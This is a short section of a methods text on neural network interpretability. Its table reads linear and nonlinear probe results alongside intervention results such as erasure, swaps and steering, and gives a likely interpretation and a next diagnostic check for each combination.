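### Reading the two results together

The table applies to probes that have passed the earlier controls. "As predicted" means the output changes to the particular answer the hypothesis requires, and random directions don't have the same effect.

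| Probe result | Intervention result | Most likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| one unit reads the feature | silencing it does nothing | other units carry it too, or the unit is idle | silence groups of units, then erase the feature's direction |
| a linear probe reads it | a swap or edit changes the output as predicted | the network uses the feature, at least partly through this direction | test new inputs, and check that other features stay the same |
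| a linear probe reads it | erasure does nothing | the feature is idle, or the network uses another copy or a nonlinear trace | erase it at several layers, then try a swap |
| a linear probe reads it | the output gets worse in many ways | the intervention damaged other features | use a weaker intervention and measure its selectivity |
| a linear probe reads it | steering does nothing | the wrong layer or direction, a shift that doesn't suit every input, or an idle feature | try later layers, then a swap |
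| a linear probe fails | a linear swap changes the output as predicted | the probe missed a usable code, or the swap joined unrelated directions | refit the probe, delete the subspace and compare the two directions |
| only a nonlinear probe reads it | a nonlinear swap changes the output as predicted | the network uses a nonlinear code, or the map does the work | repeat on an untrained network, with new names or objects |
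| every probe fails | no intervention has an effect | no sign of the feature at this location | try other layers and tokens, then a feature the network is known to use |
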